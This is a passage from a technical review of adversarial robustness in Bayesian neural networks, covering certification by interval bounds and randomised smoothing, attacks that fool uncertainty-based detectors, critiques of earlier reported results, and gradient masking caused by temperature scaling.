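A network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, as happened to the HMC networks that had withstood PGD in 2020. A robustness certificate proves that no input within the perturbation budget changes the predicted label, so it holds against every attack within that budget. In practice, the budgets are small and the calculations are slow, and for a Bayesian network the proof has to cover a whole distribution of weights.

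A sound method never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, but it may fail to certify a robust input. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs whose predicted label is both correct and certified, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

### Safe networks and safe decisions

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify two different properties. Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker can reach and $S$ the set of outputs that give the correct label. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on all of $T$:

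$$P_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{Prob}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(\forall x \in T:\ f^w(x) \in S\big).$$

Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction, which is what the defender uses. It requires that

$$\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[p(c \mid x, w)\big] = y \quad \text{for all } x \in T.$$

Neither property implies the other. In the earlier toy case of the networks $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 - 2x_2$, an attacker who changes $x_2$ can fool each network separately but not their average, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero although the averaged decision is safe. Conversely, suppose 60% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 throughout $T$, and the rest give it 0.01. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.6, but the averaged probability is 0.31 and the decision is wrong.

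The threat model for $P_{\text{safe}}$ also allows for an attacker who sees the sampled weights before choosing a perturbation, whereas decision robustness assumes the usual white-box attacker, who needs one perturbation that changes the decision made from the averaged prediction.

### Intervals on inputs and weights

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with an interval certain to contain it. In a deterministic network, only the inputs start with intervals. For a Bayesian network, Wicker and colleagues also put an interval around each weight, so one calculation covers every network whose weights lie in those intervals. The product of a weight and an input is smallest and largest at the endpoints of their intervals, so it is enough to check four products for each pair, then add up the smallest ones for the lower bound and the largest ones for the upper bound.

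Here is a unit with two inputs and no bias:

| | Input | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.36, 0.66] |
| Second | [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.6, −0.4] | [−0.18, −0.04] |
| Sum | | | [0.18, 0.62] |

If the sum is the true class's lead over the only other class, the positive lower limit means that every network in the box classifies every input in the region correctly. With the weights fixed at 1 and −0.5, the interval would be [0.25, 0.55], so the uncertainty in the weights widens the interval by almost half. In a deeper network, one applies the activation function to both ends of the interval and passes the result to the next layer.

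The intervals become looser with depth because the method ignores the dependence between units. If two units both compute $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.3, 0.3]. Linear bound propagation keeps the limits as linear functions of the inputs and weights, which cancel in this example. The tighter bounds need more computation, which grows quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly. In tests on models of physical systems, *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that CROWN, a common linear method, needed substantially more memory than plain intervals.

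### Adding up the boxes

One box says nothing about the networks outside it. Wicker and colleagues therefore draw several weight vectors from the posterior, build a box around each, and propagate the input region through all of them. If the safe boxes $H_i$ do not overlap, their probabilities add up to a lower limit:

$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \sum_i P(H_i).$$

For independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. If both weights in the example have a standard deviation of 0.05, the box extends two standard deviations in each direction and has probability $0.954^2 \approx 0.91$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.91.

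For the averaged decision, each box $J_i$ contributes the lowest probability that any of its networks gives the true class on any allowed input:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big] \ \ge\ \sum_i P(J_i)\ \min_{x' \in T,\ w \in J_i} p(y \mid x', w).$$

The formula assumes that every network outside the boxes gives the true class zero probability. In the example, a lead of 0.18 corresponds to a probability of 0.545, so the lower bound is $0.91 \times 0.545 = 0.496$, just below the required 0.5. The decision is nevertheless safe, because the lead averages 0.25 even on the worst input. Widening the box to 2.5 standard deviations raises the bound to 0.53, which is enough to prove the decision safe.

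This works easily with two weights, but not with many. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that with 1,000 weights, a box reaching three standard deviations contains only about 7% of the networks. With 100,000 weights, a box has to reach about 4.5 standard deviations to contain half of the networks, and the bounds must hold for every combination of weights in that box, however extreme.

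### Results that need correcting

The largest application in the 2023 paper is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 40 small networks of about 5,000 parameters each. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. In 61 hours, they certified 74% of these as safe ($P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98) and about 21% as unsafe (below 0.05). On MNIST, the average lower limit on the true class's averaged probability stayed above one half up to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.075. That network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and each image took about 25 seconds on one processor core.

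These figures don't fit the stated settings, so either the calculation or its description must be wrong. The weight distributions were independent Gaussians, and each calculation used five boxes reaching 2.5 standard deviations. Such a box contains 98.8% of one weight's probability, but only about $10^{-27}$ of the probability for 5,000 weights, so five of them cannot add up to 0.98. For the MNIST network, with about 100,000 weights, the formula gives almost zero.

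Batten and colleagues found an error of this kind in the code for the method's first version, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). The code calculated how much of each weight's range the boxes covered together, then multiplied the results. Suppose there are two weights centred on zero, one box contains all networks with both weights negative, and another contains all those with both positive. Each box has probability 0.25, so the total is 0.5. But the boxes together cover each weight's full range, so the code would return 1. The 2023 paper extends this method and came out before Batten and colleagues reported the error.

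They also improved the method by growing each box in steps until the proof fails, and by growing it further in directions that appear harmless based on the gradient. The table compares the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the improved method and the corrected original.

| Network | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
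| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

The last row has a budget of zero, meaning no attacker, yet the limit is only half the clean accuracy. This gap is due entirely to the uncertain weights, even though only the last three layers of that network are Bayesian. Most of the MNIST networks came from the 2020 paper and were almost deterministic, with standard deviations of around 0.00001. Batten and colleagues trained the one with two layers of 50 to have a distribution about 100 times wider.

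### Bounds inside the training loss

A defender who fixes a finite set of sampled networks and always averages their outputs does not need weight boxes. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues certify such an average in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They run interval bound propagation on each network separately, then average the lower limits for the true class and the upper limits for every other class. If the true class's average lower limit is above every other class's average upper limit, the label is guaranteed. This approach suits HMC posteriors well because they already consist of sampled networks. If the defender draws new networks for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

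The same paper builds the bounds into training. It replaces the usual likelihood of a label with a mixture of the clean case and the worst case within a budget $\eta$:

$$\lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \eta} p(y \mid x', w), \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

Finding the minimum exactly is intractable, so each training step draws one set of weights and propagates the input intervals through that network. It then takes the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible scores for the others, and applies the softmax. If the true class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and this bound is 0.5, the mixture of the two is 0.6 and the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The bound is differentiable, so it works with both variational inference and HMC.

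Adv-BNN uses PGD at this point, which can underestimate the worst-case loss. Interval bounds give an upper bound on that loss, so lowering the bound lowers the maximum possible value of the true loss. However, the result is a generalised posterior, as with the proactive defence of Arce and colleagues.

Including interval bounds in the training loss greatly improved certified accuracy. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, networks with ordinary Bayesian training had a certified accuracy of zero, even the HMC network that resisted PGD. Training on PGD examples gave about 80% accuracy under PGD, but certified accuracy remained zero. With interval bounds in the loss, the best network, which had one hidden layer of 512 units, reached a certified accuracy of about 75%. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 reached about 50% at a budget of 1/255, with a clean accuracy of around 60%. A certified accuracy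 of zero doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight.

This kind of training can also lower clean accuracy. In the 2023 paper, a network with 471,000 parameters told two kinds of traffic sign apart with 98% accuracy after ordinary training, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images. With certified training, its accuracy fell to 72%.

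### Noise on the input instead of the weights

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual layers. It keeps the weights fixed, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and returns the label with the most votes:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathrm{Prob}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a vote share of at least $p > 1/2$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

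$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The theorem holds because the noise distributions around the clean and attacked images overlap. The attacker's best case is a network whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image a distance $r$ towards that plane lowers the vote share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which is the largest drop possible for any network. In the example, an attack of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and an attack must reach length 0.64 before it can remove the majority.

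Since the true vote share is unknown, the defender estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. A typical procedure takes 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 10,000 more to count votes, and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,000 of the 10,000 votes agree, the lower limit is about 0.89 and the radius shrinks to 0.61. With 90 votes out of 100, the radius would be below 0.4. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.6 with 10,000 samples and 1.9 with 100,000.

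The guarantee holds for any network, but it is useful only if the network can classify noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that standard smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 when the network was trained with noise and 4.8% when it wasn't.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

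SmoothAdv improved on the original method in 2019 by training the network on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and distorts the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that causes especially harmful distortions and train the classifier on the distorted images.

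| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing, 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoising with fine-tuning, 2022 | 69.6% | 57.0% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

On ImageNet, the 2025 method certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% for the 2022 method. With only 100 test images, differences of this size are within sampling error.

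Smoothing has done better than certified Bayesian training on CIFAR-10. The 2021 Bayesian network certified about 50% of images against changes of up to 1/255 in every value. These changes have an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.22, so a certificate with radius 0.25 covers them all. The original smoothing method had already certified 61.0% at that radius, although with a much larger network and a small chance of error.

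These radii are still small compared with 1.74, the $\ell_2$ length of the largest perturbation that the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows on CIFAR-10. On 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet images, a radius of 1.0 guarantees protection against changes of only about 0.7/255 to every value.

### Cheaper certificates

Lin and colleagues found that smoothing with 100,000 samples on a data-centre graphics processor took 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet. Their own method took 0.7 and 10.8 seconds. It puts a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights and treats the rest of the network as linear around the image, so the weight uncertainty and input noise together become a Gaussian over the class scores. It then converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution and draws the votes from it.

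They report 83.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, and 75.2% at 1.0, for a network trained without noise. These figures are not valid certificates. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 28, much too far for a linear approximation to be accurate, and the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet, not the approximation error. When the real network was used to classify the noisy images, smoothing certified just 8.4% even at radius zero. The figures cannot describe the unsmoothed network either, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks score below 9% under attack at 0.25.

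In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee to save computation. They use a test on one noisy copy of the image to decide whether to approve a prediction. They set the test's threshold on held-out images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved after an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing approved 70.1% of images with 2,000 passes through the network per image. The single-copy test approved 56.1% with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Running full smoothing only on the images that the single-copy test rejected raised the share approved to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes.

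The 5% is an average over inputs, so an attacker who can choose which image to attack may pick one for which the test fails. The ordinary smoothing certificate avoids this problem because it applies to each image separately.

### Certified labels and confidence

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that gave every image the same label would get the largest possible radius every time. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labelled, so one in five certified labels was wrong.

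An attack can also change a smoothed classifier's confidence without changing its label. Suppose the classifier reports its vote share as its confidence. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a clean share of 0.9, an attack of length 0.3 cannot change the label, but the theorem allows the share to be anywhere between 0.75 and 0.97. If the system abstains below 0.8, an attacker may be able to make it abstain on an input it classifies correctly while staying within the certified radius.

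Bounds on the averaged probability can limit such attacks. In one example from the 2023 paper, the probability of "speed limit" for a real sign stays above 0.81 for all changes up to 2/255. For a nonsense sign, no class can exceed 0.75. The doubts about the weight boxes apply here too. A bigger limitation is that even a correct bound wouldn't show that the confidence is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often answers given with 81% confidence are right, and calculations around a single image can't establish that.

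The 2021 paper suggests that certified training improves calibration, because the networks became less certain about unfamiliar images. But on CIFAR-10 their entropy also rose on familiar images, so they may simply have become underconfident. Wicker and colleagues compared entropies and average confidences but did not report a calibration error. Certifying calibration under attack requires a separate bound that uses the labels of a whole set of images.

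## Four Bayesian methods under the same attacks

The dropout, HMC and spectral-penalty experiments that Feng and colleagues corrected used different networks, datasets and budgets, so they cannot show whether one kind of posterior resists attack better than another. Feng and colleagues therefore trained new networks with four Bayesian methods and attacked them in the same way. Under PGD, none was appreciably more accurate than a deterministic network. Most were also less uncertain about attacked images than clean ones, although HMC on MNIST was an exception.

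The other methods were dropout sampling, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. The mean-field method used an independent Gaussian for each weight, as in Adv-BNN, but was trained on clean images. Function-space variational inference had given some of the best uncertainty estimates on ordinary data.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

Ordinary variational inference penalises a weight distribution for departing from a prior over weights. But it is hard to say what a sensible prior over millions of weights would be. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead compare the functions that the weights produce:

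$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \sup_X \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X))\,\|\,p(f(X))\big).$$

Here $X$ is any finite set of inputs and $f(X)$ is the network's outputs on $X$. One can choose a prior that is very uncertain about unfamiliar images, so that the penalty discourages confident predictions on them.

Computing the penalty requires two approximations. The first treats the network as linear in its weights around their mean $m$. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$, the outputs are also Gaussian, with mean $f(X; m)$ and covariance $JSJ^\top$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the one-weight network $f(x) = wx$, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives an output at $x = 3$ with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.3. The divergence between two such Gaussians has a closed form.

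In the second approximation, each training step draws a few batches of "context" images and uses the batch with the largest divergence, instead of searching over all possible input sets. For CIFAR-10, these images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, Rudner and colleagues measured a calibration error of 2.6% for their method, compared with 4.0% for both dropout and mean-field inference. Its uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.92 for the other two. But an ensemble of ordinary networks did about as well, with a calibration error of 1.9% and the same AUC.

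Training with the context images encourages the model to be uncertain about unfamiliar kinds of image. An attacked photograph lies within 8/255 of a familiar one, and nothing in the objective specifically rewards high uncertainty on such images.

### No gain in robust accuracy

The attacker in the four-method comparison has white-box access. It runs PGD for 40 steps, using the loss on the average prediction of 10 sampled networks at each step, while the defender averages the predictions of 100. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The network is a small convolutional one for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which is too large for HMC.

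Clean accuracy was about 99% on MNIST, 92–93% on FashionMNIST and 93–95% on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

| | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
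| Function-space | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Deterministic | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

The Bayesian methods keep a few per cent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but the deterministic network keeps as much, so this is not evidence of robustness. Feng and colleagues did not tune their attacks to bring accuracy to zero, and they think a better attack could do so.

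The FGSM columns show that results from a one-step attack can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, function-space inference appears to add 20 points of robust accuracy under FGSM, but the whole gain disappears under PGD. Even so, *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which proposes a Bayesian network with little extra computation, used FGSM on CIFAR-10 to support its claim of better robustness.

The Bayesian networks had no advantage at smaller budgets either. Robust accuracy at these budgets varied widely with the random seed, prior variance, learning rate and length of training, so a comparison of one Bayesian network with one deterministic network could favour either by chance.

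### Scoring a detector

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The system rejects the most uncertain $r$ per cent and classifies the rest. Average selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%:

$$\mathrm{ASA} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=0}^{99} \mathrm{acc}(r).$$

Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, and accuracy starts at 50%. A useless detector rejects both kinds equally often, so accuracy and the score both stay at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images have been rejected. If an attack completely reverses the ranking, the detector rejects all the clean images first and accuracy falls to zero.

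Feng and colleagues give the maximum as 87.5% and the minimum as 12.5%, but these figures assume that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. If a perfect detector rejects 250 attacked images from a set of 500 clean and 500 attacked ones, 500 of the remaining 750 are correct, which is 67% rather than the 75% that the linear assumption gives. The correct limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%, so a score just above 15% means complete failure.

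The score also depends on how many attacked images the network still classifies correctly. Under FGSM, function-space inference scored 88.5% on MNIST, above the supposed maximum, because it still classified 42% of the attacked digits correctly. Scores under PGD are easier to interpret because the networks classify almost none of the attacked images correctly.

### Attacking the label, then the uncertainty

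Attacks on a Bayesian model's uncertainty go back to work on Gaussian processes, where early results were more hopeful. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) rejected any input for which a Gaussian process classifier's mean or variance fell outside the range of 95% of clean inputs. This check caught many attacks on a spam filter but worked poorly for classifiers that detected malware or told 3s from 8s. The attacks were not designed to evade the check.

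A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, designed one that was. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier confident in the wrong label without raising its uncertainty:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{unc}(x).$$

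The attack succeeded against the Gaussian process every time, although the confidence was often just below the target, at about 0.948. On the digit tasks, the perturbations were hardly larger than those from attacks optimised only for confidence. A Bayesian neural network also misclassified many of these inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. It was usually more uncertain about its mistakes on Carlini–Wagner examples made for an ordinary network. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence.

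Feng and colleagues introduced PGD+, an attack with the same two aims. It runs 40 PGD steps to change the label, then 40 more to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, always staying within the budget around the original image. The attacker doesn't need the true label and can use the network's own prediction instead.

The order of the two stages matters because lowering the entropy usually strengthens whichever label is ahead, which on a clean image is normally the correct one. After the first stage, the wrong label might lead by 0.6 to 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the second stage moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.20 and the error becomes harder to reverse. In trials, PGD+ did better than 80 steps on the label alone or on a weighted sum of the two aims.

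The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent.

| | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | – | – |
| Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Mean-field | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

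Plain PGD pushes every approximate method well below chance, although it targets only the label. The second stage of PGD+ has the largest effect on function-space inference on MNIST, where it halves the score. For dropout on MNIST, it makes the attack slightly weaker, so PGD+ is not always the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the three approximations have PGD+ scores within half a point of one another, although Feng and colleagues suggest that function-space inference held up better than the others on the larger networks.

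### The HMC exception

HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST even under PGD+, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative. Its errors were also less confident, with an average cross-entropy of 4.5 on the images the system kept, compared with 10 or more for the other methods. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored below chance but clearly above the other methods.

This is weak evidence that a better approximation to the posterior gives a better warning, partly because it isn't clear how good the approximation was. The paper describes training on 10,000 images, discarding the first 100 networks and keeping the next 100, with 20 time steps of 0.001 between networks. If the momentum was standard Gaussian, each move would change a weight by about 0.02, and 100 moves would change it by only about 0.2, even with nothing pulling it back. The sampled networks may therefore all come from one small region of weight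 space.

The clean accuracy of about 96% in the description also conflicts with the 99.3% in the results. Feng and colleagues say the network has 100,000 parameters, but the layers they list have more than 400,000 in total.

The detection results also lack a deterministic network for comparison. Its predictions have an entropy too, so the table does not show whether any of the Bayesian methods detected adversarial examples better than a deterministic network would. An attack designed specifically for HMC might lower HMC's score further.

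### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

People also use Bayesian networks to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues tested this with an equal mix of ordinary and unfamiliar images. Their attacker changes only the unfamiliar images, using PGD to lower the network's total uncertainty about them.

The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, with the source of the unfamiliar images in brackets.

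| | MNIST (clothes) | FashionMNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 → 47.2 | 77.6 → 45.1 | – |
| Dropout | 83.9 → 20.0 | 77.1 → 21.4 | 77.5 → 15.3 |
| Mean-field | 83.9 → 18.0 | 75.3 → 16.8 | 79.2 → 15.3 |
| Function-space | 84.1 → 15.5 | 76.8 → 15.2 | 80.5 → 15.2 |

On MNIST, all four methods scored almost perfectly before the attack. After it, the approximate methods scored close to the minimum, and even HMC was slightly worse than chance. Function-space inference, whose training explicitly encourages uncertainty about unfamiliar images, scored lowest after the attack on all three datasets.

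The damage depends on how the system decides what to reject. If it always sends the most uncertain tenth of its inputs to a person, ordinary images replace the disguised ones in that tenth, so the person checks valid inputs while the system accepts the attacker's images. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the system would still accept the disguised images, but it would reject no more ordinary ones than before.

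Feng and colleagues say FGSM was too weak to reverse the ranking, which fits the CIFAR-10 results, where scores stayed above 70%. But on FashionMNIST, a single FGSM step pushed three of the four methods below chance, and function-space inference fell to 28.9%.

### Steering any prediction

An attacker may want something more specific than low entropy, such as a higher valuation. The researchers behind the 2025 attack-channel defence cover such aims in a separate paper on attacks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose any function $g$ of the input and outcome, and a target $G^*$ for its predicted average:

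$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mathbb{E}[g(x', y) \mid x', D] - G^*\big\|^2 .$$

The gradient is the product of two averages over the posterior, which measure how far the prediction is from the target and how the prediction changes with the input. The attack estimates each average from separate random draws, because shared draws would correlate the errors in the two estimates and bias the product.

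A second attack specifies a whole target distribution, for example with twice the mean and four times the variance, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that target and the model's prediction. This gradient contains a ratio of averages, which is harder to estimate because dividing by a noisy estimate introduces bias. If the true denominator is 1 but its estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the reciprocal averages 1.33 instead of 1. The attack removes this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which adds randomly chosen corrections computed from samples of different sizes.

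The first regression experiments tested Bayesian linear models. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the attack raised the average error in predicted wine quality from 0.90 to 4.75, on scores that only range from 3 to 8. On California house prices, a budget of 0.2 raised the error from 0.80 to 2.31. But the predicted mean of a linear model depends only on the average coefficients, so a deterministic model with those coefficients would be just as easy to attack.

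Raising the uncertainty was harder. In a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction is

$$\sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x ,$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of data. The attacker can change only the second term, which is tiny with 1,000 independent data points. The attack had more effect with 10 points, and also with 1,000 points whose two features had a correlation of 0.98. Strong correlation leaves a direction in which the data hardly vary, and the model remains uncertain there.

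Arce and colleagues also imagine a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, which uses a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units. With a budget of 0.5, the winery raised the predicted value of a bottle from 1.4 to the target of 3. In another test, a budget of 0.7 raised the probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

The winery didn't need to know the network's design, since attacks built on a different one worked almost as well. When it had a third of the training data, its attack left the prediction 0.73 from the target. When it knew only the seven least useful features, the prediction was 1.36 from the target. Arce and colleagues call that reasonably effective, but the prediction from the unaltered measurements was already only 1.6 away.

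For classification, they attacked a small variational network trained on MNIST and used images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy is not the average of a fixed function $g$, so the attack targets the class probabilities. To raise entropy, for example, the target is one tenth for each digit. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5 made the network very uncertain about ordinary digits. Making it confident about letters was harder, but perturbations within the same limit nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

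This budget allows far smaller changes than the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 in the four-method comparison. The network also had only two hidden layers of ten units, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

### A checklist for robustness claims

Feng and colleagues made seven recommendations based on the faults they had found. The right-hand column lists earlier results that each recommended check would have exposed or at least called into question.

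| Check | Earlier results |
|---|---|
| Use the strongest suitable attack, on the loss of the averaged prediction | The 2020 HMC tests and the spectral-norm penalty; FGSM tests by Rawat and colleagues and in *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* |
| Apply the softmax only once | The HMC, cats-and-dogs and spectral-norm tests |
| Fix the normalisation layers but keep dropout on | The cats-and-dogs detector |
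| Check that gradients do not vanish during the attack | The HMC networks with very large scores |
| Raise the budget; if the model still resists, attack fixed networks from the posterior | The HMC tests; PremiUm-CNN, using its mean weights |
| Try AutoAttack if PGD fails | PremiUm-CNN and ensemble density propagation, both still untested in this way |
| Attack everything the system relies on, including its uncertainty | The detector of Feinman and colleagues; AEGIS |

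The first check also applies to Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. They reported much higher robustness for Bayesian networks, but they used attacks made for a deterministic network.

Feng and colleagues also found the first two faults in the code for the 2021 method that trains Bayesian networks with interval bounds. The code gave an HMC network 40% robust accuracy on FashionMNIST at an attack budget of 0.1, but they would expect about 6% under a correct attack.

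The list leaves out some known faults. It doesn't include the attack's step size, which was wrong in the spectral-norm code, and checking it wouldn't reveal a badly trained baseline, such as the one Zimmermann retuned for the Adv-BNN comparison.

### Later evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the four-method comparison or published a rebuttal. The closest independent support comes from Arce and colleagues, who used their own attacks and also found that small changes made a variational network's uncertainty unreliable.

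The comparison covers only three datasets of small images, and none of its networks had adversarial training. It refutes the idea that a posterior fitted to clean data is robust by itself, but does not test what a weight distribution might add to a network trained on attacked images. Feng and colleagues call for methods that combine adversarial training with proper Bayesian inference, and for tests of these methods' uncertainty as well as their accuracy. They leave open how well HMC would perform on larger networks, and whether detection works better against smaller perturbations.

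## When miscalibration looks like robustness

The HMC networks of 2020 seemed to resist PGD partly because their scores were so large that the gradient rounded to zero. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced the same kind of false robustness in an ordinary text classifier by changing a single number. This tripled the classifier's accuracy under attack without altering its answer to any given input, but the whole gain disappeared once the attacker corrected for the change.

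### One number that changes every confidence

The number is the temperature $T$. A classifier computes a score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by $T$ before the softmax:

$$p(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a positive constant $T$. This changes the model's confidence but not its predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest. Developers normally fit $T$ on held-out examples to improve calibration.

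Suppose the true class leads its only rival by 2:

| Temperature | Lead after scaling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the rival's probability is about 2 in a billion. Just below 1, the usual 32-bit numbers are about 60 billionths apart, so the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

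$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1-p}{T}\,\nabla_x (z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{rival}}),$$

where $p$ is the confidence in the true class. If $p$ is exactly 1, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

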